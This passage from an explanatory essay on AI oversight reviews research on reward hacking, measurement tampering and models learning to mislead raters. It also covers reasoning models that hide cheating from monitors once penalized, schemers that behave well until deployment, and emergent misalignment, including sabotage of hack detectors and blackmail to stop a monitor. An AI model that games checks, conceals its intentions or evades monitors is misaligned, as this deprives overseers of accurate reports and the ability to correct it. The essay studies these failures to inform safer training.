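where F(t) is how often the base model produces such outputs by itself. For example, let t be a million and c be 100, so that the model produces an extreme output once in 10,000 attempts. If F(t) = 1/t², which is heavy-tailed, the average reward rises by at least about 100 at a cost of less than 0.002. If F(t) = e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed, the same gain costs about 100, so a penalty can rule it out.

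The other 9,999 outputs are as good as before, so the true value stays at about the base model's level while the measured reward can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the result is only that training fails to improve the true value.

The theorem requires heavy-tailed errors and a light-tailed true value. It proves only that such models exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that if a developer maximizes reward minus a penalty, the reward and the distance will more likely grow together, which could allow real improvement. They are more worried about developers who hold the distance at a fixed value. To raise the measured reward further, the system then has to make its rare hacks more extreme, and it can compensate by giving worse ordinary answers.

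The outcome is much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. True value then rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty, provided that it has no upper bound. But independence is a strong condition, and it isn't enough for the errors to average zero. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model rates very good and very bad outputs perfectly but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2 on middling ones. A rating of 8 then requires either a middling output with an error about four standard deviations above zero, or a brilliant output with true quality eight standard deviations above average. The middling output is far more likely, so if the developer selects hard enough, the selected outputs will be mediocre.

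Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. A model that used the best of these 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.02 points of reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13. They could not search every possible input, and they warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. Their best guess is that Gao and colleagues saw a decline because errors and true value are not independent, and outputs with very high errors also tend to be bad.

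Capping the reward prevents the catastrophic case but can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward gets the same reward whether it loses a lot or everything.

### Whether partly good checking helps

The discussion so far treats the overseer's errors as fixed. People can reduce them where checking an answer is easier than producing one, and Leike argues that AI help can widen this advantage. A programmer may struggle to find the bugs in a large program, but if another model points to a possible bug, the programmer can check that one spot.

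Wentworth and Christiano disagreed about how far this goes. Their example was an AI that writes proposals for aligning AI and a human who judges them. Wentworth argued that, of all the possible ten-page documents that would look like good proposals to the judge, only an exponentially small fraction would be good, because being good is a complicated extra condition. A system that only searches for proposals that look good would then almost certainly find a bad one.

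Another participant illustrated this with rough numbers. Of all documents 10,000 bits long, perhaps 2²⁰⁰ look promising to a human reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. If a system picks at random among the promising ones, its chance of being right is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. More careful review would shrink the promising set. He guessed that 2³⁰⁰ documents would pass during training, 2²⁰⁰ if Christiano thought for a month, and 2¹⁵⁰ if he thought for five years. On these invented figures, five years of thought would rule out almost every bad proposal that passed in training, but a random survivor would still almost certainly be wrong.

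Christiano replied that the argument applies equally to human authors. If it were sound, almost everything that people write to look like good alignment work would be persuasive but bad, which he thought was "kind of true and kind of not true". The argument also doesn't depend on how intelligent the judge is, which he took as a sign that it misses what matters. He agreed that in a short evaluation, fooling the judge is obviously easier than doing good work. But in a long one, with well-informed critics pointing out flaws, he expected doing good work to quickly become easier, though this depends on the kind of work.

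Wentworth answered that human authors can inspect their own thinking, so they can trust the process that produced a proposal as well as the finished text. He thought an AI could more easily present reasoning that people can follow but that it had not used. Christiano summed up Wentworth's position as the claim that evaluation isn't easier than generation until the evaluator is almost perfect, and called this obviously wrong. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement, and the exchange ended there.

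The counting argument assumes that a system is about equally likely to come up with any of the persuasive documents. But a language model starts out by imitating people, many of whom were trying to be right, so its first proposals are much more likely to be right than a randomly chosen persuasive document. Training it only on how good its proposals look can then move it away from that starting point. Gao and colleagues, whose formulas measure roughly this distance, found that true reward rises at first even with a flawed judge. This is some evidence that partly good evaluation helps, up to a point that depends on how good it is.

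In the discussion of cryptography, one participant had no doubt that recognizing a good cipher is easier than inventing one, and that recognizing an attack is easier than devising one. Another replied that designing AES, a standard encryption method, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognize a good cipher. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure.

A judge who rejects many good proposals mostly wastes computing time, because the AI can write more, but one who accepts a bad proposal may act on it. Strict judging therefore tends to reduce performance rather than let bad proposals through, but only if the judge can see what is wrong with them.

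### Refreshing the overseer's judgments during training

Reward models go wrong mostly on outputs unlike those in their training data, so developers can pause, collect new ratings of what the system now produces, and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a model covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, every round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

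R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refreshing therefore adds βd log k, or about 1.4βd for four rounds instead of one. This estimate assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up. It must fail when the rounds become very short. Refreshing also does not reduce the random noise that lowers α.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much refreshing helps in real training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. Stronger Claude models stood in for human experts. Each expert wrote detailed feedback on a limited number of outputs, and a copy of the smaller model learned from this feedback to grade the rest. Ye and Benton then compared the result with training on the expert's own grades throughout, measuring the recovered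 share as in the weak-to-strong experiments.

When the grader had no expert feedback, training recovered 8% of the possible improvement for stories and 39% for experiment plans, even though the researchers used the expert's ratings to stop before quality fell. Putting the expert's guidance in the grader's instructions recovered about 35% on both tasks, which for experiment plans was no better than giving no guidance. Updates to the guidance after the first did little. Retraining the grader on fresh feedback worked much better. It recovered all of the improvement for experiment plans with a tenth of the expert's ratings. For stories, it recovered around 80% with as little as a twentieth of the ratings, and all of the improvement with about a third.

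The expert's written feedback mattered a great deal. A grader that learned only from the expert's numerical scores became more accurate after every update, but the story writer still over-optimized against it within 200 training steps each time. Ye and Benton also found over-optimization difficult to reverse, so the timing of the updates can matter as well as their number.

They ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. More importantly, their experts were much stronger than the models they judged. The experiments therefore deal with an overseer who judges well but has little time, not one who can't follow the work. Refreshing the grader brings it back into line with the expert, but if the expert shares the volunteers' mistake about mushrooms, every update will train the same mistake into the grader again.

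### What the overrated outputs contain

In Kwa and colleagues' catastrophic case, the system ends up about as useful as it was before training, while Gao and colleagues' formulas allow it to become worse than that without limit. Neither result has a term for what the system is trying to do, so a row of question marks and a forged test result count the same if the reward model overrates them equally.

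Christiano describes two video-labelling systems that would behave alike on ordinary footage. One predicts which label a person would choose, and the other works out what the video shows, much as a person does. Given a video of a written offer to pay $100 to anyone who labels it an apple, the first system might answer "apple", because a person might take the money. Davis thinks current language models mostly resemble the second system, because they get most of their abilities from imitating human text. Wentworth doubts this, arguing that bribery is a simple idea and that training on internet text should make it easier for a model to predict how raters go wrong.

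Davis asked why, in that case, GPT-4 didn't threaten or bribe its raters. Wentworth answered that threats and bribes wouldn't earn high ratings, because raters know the model can't hurt or pay them. He expected trickery to work better, and researchers have since trained models that mislead human raters. Gao and colleagues wrote that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for models that are.

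## How training can reward deception and tampering

A system can knowingly exploit its overseer's mistakes only if it knows something the overseer doesn't. Informed oversight, which Christiano had assumed for his approval-directed agents, would remove this advantage by giving the overseer whatever the system knows about its proposed action. The overseer wouldn't need to understand the system fully, but this would still be hard to achieve.

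Christiano first illustrated the problem with an AI that makes art. The developer wants original paintings, and an overseer rates each one. But nobody can tell whether a painting is original by looking at it, because originality depends on which other paintings the AI drew on. If the AI consulted a database of pictures, the overseer can check which ones it opened. But if training has stored somebody's painting in the AI's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), there is no such record, so the AI can copy the painting and the overseer will reward it for originality.

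Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, didn't see why it mattered whether an AI can make original art, and asked for an example with higher stakes. Christiano's other example was a computer network whose owner wants an AI to protect it. The owner rewards the AI whenever it looks as if nobody has attacked, so training favours whatever leads the owner to conclude that the network is safe. The AI could achieve this by keeping attackers out or by disabling the detector that reveals them. Even an owner who watches every bit that crosses the network may miss an attack, because harmless and harmful traffic can look alike.

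In both examples, the overseer rewards the AI for appearing to succeed, which it can do without actually succeeding. The network example is more dangerous because the AI has also removed the owner's means of finding out. This lets an attacker continue undetected, whereas a plagiarized painting gets no worse over time.

### Rewarding only what the overseer understands

Dai suggested that the overseer should give an action a low rating if they can't see why it's good. Approval-directed agents work this way, and Dai had assumed that Christiano still had them in mind. Dai expected amplification to make up for any lost performance.

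Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that intelligent behaviour may depend heavily on such actions. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Under Dai's rule, the system could never take such actions. Amplification might eventually produce an overseer who understands them, but by then the system could find cleverer actions that the new overseer doesn't understand.

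Dai asked why the overseer couldn't notice that the action works and reward it for that. Christiano answered that if overseers accept the argument "well it worked, didn't it?", the system may again know something they don't, such as why the action only seemed to work. They would then be in the same position as the network's owner. Christiano later attributed part of the confusion to having discussed two proposals at once. As with the particle accelerator, an overseer who rewards only what they understand gets an uncompetitive system, and the obvious fix, rewarding results, makes the system unsafe.

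Dai also proposed requiring the system to explain each action. Christiano had two doubts. First, overseers sometimes need help to see why an action is bad, and a system that optimizes for approval has no incentive to provide that help. A second system could provide it, but that would be debate, and nobody knows whether debate works well enough. Second, some of a system's knowledge comes from complicated patterns in its training data, and a few hints may not be enough to convey them. Dai wondered whether the overseer could study the same data. Christiano thought this gave some hope, but no guarantee that the overseer would learn as much from the data as the system had.

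To reward good explanations directly, a developer could add a bonus to the overseer's rating of the action, based on how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this fails when a good explanation lowers the rating. If a candid explanation earns a bonus of 2 points but reveals a flaw that lowers the rating by 5, the system scores higher by being vague.

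Another participant in the discussion imagined an agent with a malicious aim that searches for plans that serve this aim, look good to the overseer and have an ordinary explanation. Giving confusing actions low ratings won't stop this agent, because its plans aren't confusing. Dai thought further training would, because a similar agent that cared slightly less about the malicious aim and slightly more about looking good would get higher ratings. Training should therefore move towards that agent, and the malicious aim should eventually disappear. The other participant agreed in theory, but said reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this in practice. Even if Dai is right, training ends with an agent that cares only about looking good, and Dai expected that too much optimization for looking good would reliably trigger flaws in the overseer's judgment.

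Perhaps the overseer could ask how much they would approve of an action if they had thought of it themselves. Christiano objected that people who make a sophisticated decision themselves usually understand why it works, unless they were lucky or found it by a very powerful search. Dai replied with a good counterexample, in which the owner of the network has an imperfect detector and tries out various defences themselves. One defence stops the detector from detecting attacks. The owner sees fewer alarms, concludes that the defence works, and uses it more. Anyone who learns from results can accidentally stop their own detector from working in this way, even without an AI. An AI trained on the alarms would try many more defences than a person could, so it would be more likely to find one like this.

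Christiano's main hope was for an overseer who is more capable than the system and can also see some of its thinking. An attacker can normally choose among many possible attacks, while the defender has to prepare for all of them. An overseer who can watch the system choose only has to prepare for the attack it chooses. But Dai pointed out that an overseer looking for hostile intentions might find none, because the system could be thinking about something unrelated in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. Training would strengthen this way of thinking because it scored well.

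One researcher thought this kind of attack should at least develop slowly, so an overseer inspecting successive versions of the system could catch it early. Dai wasn't convinced that training will always be slow, and he noted that even a crude process can find every flaw if it has enough computing power.

Dai also asked why developers should use reinforcement learning if the overseer could demonstrate good behaviour for the system to imitate. A system that only copies demonstrations gains nothing by misleading anyone. Christiano agreed that imitation removes the incentive to mislead, although the overseer would still have to check that the system hadn't acquired other aims. But he didn't see how a developer could stay competitive without reinforcement learning, unless it turned out to add nothing. Developers have since grown heavily dependent on it.

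### When deception pays

The incentive to deceive can be worked out with a little arithmetic. Suppose that a system can either do a task honestly or fake the result. Honest work succeeds with probability p, and earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A faked result also earns 1 if the overseer accepts it. The overseer catches a fake with probability q, and the system then loses c. On average,

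honest work earns p

deception earns (1 − q) − qc

so deception pays better when

(1 − q) − qc > p

Honest work is the better choice only if the overseer catches more than (1 − p) ÷ (1 + c) of the fakes. The table gives this share for a few values.

| Chance that honest work succeeds | No penalty (c = 0) | Penalty as large as the reward (c = 1) | Penalty nine times the reward (c = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
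| 90% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 70% | 35% | 7% |
| 5% | 95% | 47.5% | 9.5% |

On easy tasks, almost any checking is enough to make honest work more rewarding than faking. On a task where honest work succeeds only 5% of the time, an overseer who imposes no penalty for faking must catch more than 95% of the fakes. Otherwise, faking is rewarded at least as often as honest work. The hardest tasks are often the ones overseers are worst at checking.

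If the system sometimes fakes results during training and the inequality holds, training will make faking more common, even if the system never does this calculation. But training can't reinforce something that never happens, so a system that starts out honest may stay honest for some time even when deception would earn more reward.

The inequality also assumes that honest failures are easy to recognize. If the overseer accepted failed honest work as often as deliberate fakes, the system would do better to try honestly, since it would sometimes succeed and would lose nothing when it failed. The only advantage of faking would then be that it takes less effort. The incentive to deceive is serious when fakes convince the overseer more often than failed honest work does.

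A larger penalty can make up for weak checking. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposed a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection, an idea that goes back to Jeremy Bentham's 1789 writing on criminal punishment. In his example, an AI is supposed to write an original analysis using a library. The overseer can read only a few of the books, so they pick some at random and compare them with the analysis. As long as they have some chance of picking a book the AI copied from, a large enough penalty makes plagiarism unprofitable.

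But if p is 30% and the overseer catches only one plagiarized analysis in 1,000, the penalty has to be about 700 times the reward. A system that learns by trial and error will mostly get full marks for plagiarism. Estimating the average reward of plagiarism to within 0.1 would take roughly 49,000 attempts, and in the meantime training may reinforce it.

Saunders also says that such penalties might lead a system that isn't sure what counts as plagiarism to write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because it could accidentally repeat one of the many books about him. This would reduce performance. Much worse, the system also has an incentive to choose work in which any plagiarism would be hard to detect. Saunders found that the overseer could remove these side effects by adjusting for the true chance of detection, but the overseer will rarely know that chance. A cautious estimate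 would remove only part of the side effects.

Developers can also reward the system for admitting that it can't do a task. If an admission earns r, the system will admit failure when r is greater than both p, the expected reward for honest work, and (1 − q) − qc, the expected reward for faking. Suppose that honest work succeeds 30% of the time, the overseer catches half of all fakes, and there is no penalty for being caught. The expected reward is then 0.3 for honest work and 0.5 for faking. If r is 0.4, the system still fakes the result. If r is 0.6, it admits that it can't do the task. The developer doesn't get a result, but knows this and can do something about it, so the same weak overseer and hard task can lead to an uncompetitive system rather than a catastrophe.

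Rewarding admissions of failure can discourage honest attempts. At r = 0.6, the system will also turn down a task at which it would succeed 55% of the time, even though it had no reason to fake that one. The developer can avoid much of this loss by letting the system try first and admit failure afterwards. The expected reward for trying is then 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.82, compared with 0.6 for giving up at once. After a failed attempt, the system can't gain any more reward through honest work, so r only has to be higher than the expected reward for faking success, (1 − q) − qc. If trying takes a lot of effort, though, the system may still give up too early.

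### Models that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people. Earlier experiments had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive. The researchers wanted to see whether ordinary training would produce such models unintentionally.

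In the reading task, a small language model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. In each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. They earned more for correct verdicts.

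Training used automatic scores instead of human evaluators. For reading, the researchers tried a reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments, and a general one trained on people's preferences on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because they had noticed that evaluators mostly relied on a couple of simple tests.

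| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Share of human verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The model's answers were rarely more correct than before. It had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. People also became more confident in their wrong verdicts. The researchers then tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did no better than chance on these models,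 which had learned to mislead without anyone intending it.

The reading experiment had serious flaws, which weaken these results as evidence that ordinary training produces deceptive failure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that training had cut each passage to 482 tokens, which left the model without the information to answer the vast majority of questions. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

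Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model and full passages. They also used a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason step by step. This time accuracy rose considerably along with the reward. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original pattern by itself. They had enough compute to test only one of the three settings, and they didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators.

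In a reply published with the critique, the original team said truncation is common in popular training software and many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had deliberately kept the passage from the specific reward model, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. The critics pointed out that the paper mentioned neither choice, and that in earlier work judges who lacked the full text had other help. One reader later asked an AI model, Fable 5, to look for bugs in the original code. It also found the truncated passages, and it listed some possible faults in the training algorithm, but the reader hadn't checked whether those faults were real.

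The flawed experiment fits the inequality rather well. A model that can't see the relevant part of the passage can only guess, so it is right about half the time. A reward model that can't see the passage can't catch invented evidence. The answering model also had to pick an answer, so it got no reward for admitting that it didn't know. Training could therefore improve only its persuasiveness. The experiment shows what happens under these three conditions, but not how often ordinary training creates them, and a developer who noticed them could fix them all.

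The programming result is better supported. Training truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this and similar faults explained most of the effect. The reward had a systematic error because it ignored every mistake that the two easiest tests didn't reveal. Evaluators who relied on simple tests missed the same kind of mistake.

### False readings

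In these experiments, a persuasive argument was enough, so nobody had to interfere with a measuring instrument. The network's owner faces the other form of deceptive failure, measurement tampering.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, introduced four datasets for testing methods that detect such tampering. The researchers hoped that the AI's own knowledge could reveal the tampering, because an AI that can predict what falsified sensors will show may have to represent internally that the readings are false.

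The simplest set consists of short programs about a vault containing a diamond. A protector and a robber each take a few actions, and then three sensors report whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and something called a diamond. In some programs the diamond is gone but all three sensors still give positive readings. The researchers trained a small language model to predict the sensors' readings, then tried to tell from its internal activity whether the diamond was really there.

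The dataset had 5,000 trusted programs that were simple enough to rule out tampering, and 20,000 harder ones for which the detection methods were given the readings but not whether the diamond was there. This imitates the position of a developer who understands what an AI does early in training but not later. Half of the harder programs had three positive readings, including 10% of the total that had no diamond. Somebody who trusted three positive readings on these programs would therefore be wrong one time in five.

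One detection method uses cases where tampering failed. If one sensor reports a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered with a reading. The researchers trained a detector on the model's internal activity in such cases, then applied it to cases where all the readings agreed. Another method removes information about the readings from the model's internal activity, in the hope that what remains will show whether the diamond is there.

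Four methods clearly beat simple baselines on the diamond programs, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. They did less well on stories written by GPT-4 in which AIs had a profit target and some planned to fool an auditor instead of earning the money. A detector trained on the true answers was nearly perfect on these stories, so they contained enough information to tell fake successes from real ones. Without the true answers, none of the methods came close, and some of the simplest tended to rate the fakes above the real successes.

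In a third set, the task was to determine whether a text met a certain condition when other edits could imitate the evidence that it did. The best methods beat the baselines but again fell well short of a detector trained on the true answers. The fourth set, about whether a program is correct or merely passes its tests, is closest to a problem that developers already have. None of the methods made significant progress on it, and the new ones did worse than the simple baselines. The models were bad at predicting the test results, so they may have been unable to identify the wrong programs.

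The benchmark doesn't measure how often an AI would tamper, since the researchers and GPT-4 produced the examples and no AI learned to tamper through training. The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters. But it is a useful test of informed oversight, and the results on the stories are discouraging. The overseer there had examples of honest success, several independent readings and full access to the model's internal activity, but still couldn't reliably find out what a detector given the true answers could learn.

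### When penalties teach concealment

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which makes it easier for overseers to see what information a model has. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it sometimes cheated on the tests instead of solving the problem. Its written reasoning often made the cheating plain, and a monitor model that read it caught much more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions. GPT-4o worked well as the monitor, even though it was weaker than the model it monitored.

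The researchers then reduced the model's reward whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved. With too much, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer showed the intention and the monitor missed the cheating.

The inequality treats the chance of detection as fixed, but here the penalty changed it. The model could avoid the penalty by cheating less or by not mentioning the cheating in its reasoning, and the training rewarded both. A developer who watched only the monitor's reports would have seen reported cheating almost disappear, much as the monitor in the loan experiment reported almost no mention of nationality.

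Baker and colleagues therefore suggested that developers may have to train models without rewarding or penalizing their written reasoning, even if the resulting models are less capable or less well-behaved. A monitor whose verdicts don't affect the reward can't discourage cheating, but it can show developers that a task rewards cheating so they can fix the task. If developers penalize the reasoning instead, the model may keep cheating but stop revealing it there.

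Leaving the reasoning alone helps only while people and other models can follow it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Reasoning can become hard to follow even when a model has nothing to hide, so this isn't evidence that Astra hides its intentions. But if training does reward Astra for cheating, its developers are less likely to notice by reading its reasoning.

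## Whether learned cheating spreads to other behaviour

A coding model that fakes its test results is unreliable, but people can cope with that by checking its code more carefully or giving it less to do. They are in much more danger if learning to cheat on tests also makes a model willing to sabotage their work or seek power over them.

Penalising cheating may not prevent this. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) was unsure whether penalties would teach a system to stop misbehaving or to avoid being caught, and OpenAI's reasoning model later learned to hide its cheating.

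### What a model can learn from rewarded cheating

Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and gets full marks for one that only prints the answers the tests expect. The model could learn any of several lessons from this.

| What the model learns | Why it cheats in training | What it would probably do in use |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow trick | The trick works on this kind of task | Use the trick where it fits and otherwise work normally |
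| A general pursuit of reward | Cheating scores well | Look for any way to raise its score, including tampering |
| A view of itself as badly behaved | Cheating is what a bad assistant does | Lie or do harm even when there is no score to gain |
| A hidden long-term aim | A high score gets it deployed with its aim intact | Behave well until it can gain power, then work against its overseers |

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, explain why training alone doesn't determine which of these lessons a model learns. They think of a model as containing many cognitive patterns, roughly the habits of thought that drive its actions. Training strengthens the patterns whose actions score well. To predict a model's behaviour after training, they therefore ask which patterns would do most to cause their own selection.

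AIs with very different motivations would do equally well in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists fitness-seekers, which pursue reward or influence for its own sake; schemers, which pursue influence in order to achieve some other long-term goal; and kludges, which have a bundle of narrower aims that happened to go with reward, such as flattering the user. The highest-scoring version of each would cheat in training whenever cheating increased its reward. Their behaviour would differ only in deployment, where a schemer might disable its monitors and a kludge probably wouldn't.

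A developer who watches a model cheat in training is therefore in an awkward position. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a kludge over a schemer after watching = odds before × (chance that a kludge acts this way ÷ chance that a schemer acts this way)

If a kludge and a schemer would cheat in exactly the same places, the cheating is equally likely under either explanation, so seeing it doesn't help a developer tell which one the model is. A developer who thought a kludge nine times as likely as a schemer should still think so after seeing a thousand examples of cheating. To learn more, the developer has to test the model in situations unlike its training, where the two would act differently.

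The model leaves out some important influences, as the follow-up acknowledges. An AI may change its aims by reflecting on them, which might matter more than anything training selects for. Its aims may also change during deployment, especially once AIs can remember more and communicate with each other.

### Early evidence that cheating can spread

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic researchers tested whether minor cheating leads to worse cheating. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game. In the first, it could earn reward by agreeing with the user's political views. In a later one, it could edit a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. They then gave it a task it had not been trained on, with access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward.

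The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of them it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to cheat on the earlier tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it. The rate was very low, and the researchers had designed the tasks as steps towards tampering, but learning one kind of cheating had clearly led the model to another.

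Betley and colleagues (2025) found a more surprising kind of spread when they trained models to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. Some of these models then praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. A natural explanation is that the models had learned to play a bad character, and so did other things such a character would do. Learning a narrow coding trick can't explain the behaviour outside code, and neither can the pursuit of reward, because praising Nazis wouldn't earn any.

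### Anthropic's experiment with its own training tasks

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic combined these two lines of work in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They took a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant and told it about some ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its instructions or in invented documents added to its training data. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because a model could cheat on them. One cheat was to end the program before any test could fail.

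At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave on tests unrelated to the coding tasks, although nobody had trained it to do so. When asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about hiding its real aims and appearing well-behaved. It also cooperated with people who had harmful plans.

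Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. A developer who tested it only in chat would have thought the training had fixed the misbehaviour.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Outsiders can't repeat this experiment exactly, because they don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated it as closely as they could at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They used four open models and a set of programming problems with three built-in ways to cheat. When the instructions described the cheats, all four models learned to use them. When the descriptions appeared only in invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models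 did not.

Learned cheating spread unevenly to other behaviour. The table gives the rates of misaligned behaviour in the four runs where a model learned to cheat from documents alone. In one test, a model working for a trading firm could frame a colleague to get the firm's AI trading programme expanded. In another, it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being deployed.

| Run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting the monitor | General questions | Average over all tests |
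|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 2.5% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

Most of the average misalignment comes from the test about the colleague. The smaller Olmo model had the highest rates, but a copy trained on tasks it could not cheat on also became slightly more misaligned, so the cheating may not explain all of the increase. The researchers also used a stricter standard than Anthropic's for counting an answer as misaligned, because some answers that had been counted were only confused or academic.

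*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) offers less support for the idea that cheating spreads. Yudelson and Ivanov trained the open models GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on many kinds of coding tasks, without telling them about any cheats beforehand. Both learned to cheat often. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and once learned to replace a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on tasks unlike those in training, but they scored about zero for misalignment on five of Anthropic's six tests. GPT-OSS also scored about zero on the sixth, which Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training.

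Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward. A model with such a drive should exploit any task whose scoring it can game, but these models often tried the first trick they thought of and then gave up. In one task, they could have found the reward function by looking through the files. They rarely looked, but when they did, they successfully gamed it. The result is also relevant to the behavioral selection model, because a general drive for reward would have scored well in this training, yet the models don't seem to have developed one. The researchers can't rule out that longer or better training would have produced it.

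Both models did develop emergent misalignment when the researchers trained them directly on examples like Betley's. The invented documents in earlier experiments may have taught models to associate reward hacking with bad AIs, but cheating can spread to other behaviour without such documents. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B hints about the cheats only in its instructions, and it became clearly more misaligned when it learned to cheat. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no such increase. GPT-OSS 120b, by contrast, showed little or no spread in the British experiments as well, so the choice of model probably matters. One commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggested that safety training during earlier reinforcement learning may already have separated cheating from malice in these models.

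The published experiments may also exaggerate how often cheating spreads. Another commenter knew of several private attempts, some made before Anthropic's study, to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding cheating. These attempts failed, so they were never published. An OpenAI team ran two of Anthropic's tests on a model that seemed to pursue reward and found no misaligned answers, although that model had rarely succeeded at cheating in training.

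### Telling the model that it may cheat

Anthropic researchers found a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, they added a line to the model's instructions saying that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75% to 90%.

This result is also some of the best evidence about which lesson the model had learned. The cheating and the reward were the same with or without the extra line, so reward for cheating can't by itself have caused the sabotage. The line gave the model permission to cheat, which made cheating a way of following instructions rather than something the model had learned to associate with bad behaviour. This fits the idea that, without the line, the model had come to see itself as badly behaved.

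Jose and Stastny obtained the same benefit with Llama. They told the model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", and models that learned to cheat under this instruction behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. They then tried to teach the model this in advance, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. If this worked, it could protect a model during later training by somebody else.

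The documents seemed to work, since the model spoke more favourably of reward hacking, held to this view in debate and approved more of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores in four training runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents made no difference, there would be a 1 in 126 chance that the four runs with them had the four highest scores. Developers therefore can't rely on what a model says about cheating to predict what it will learn from doing it.

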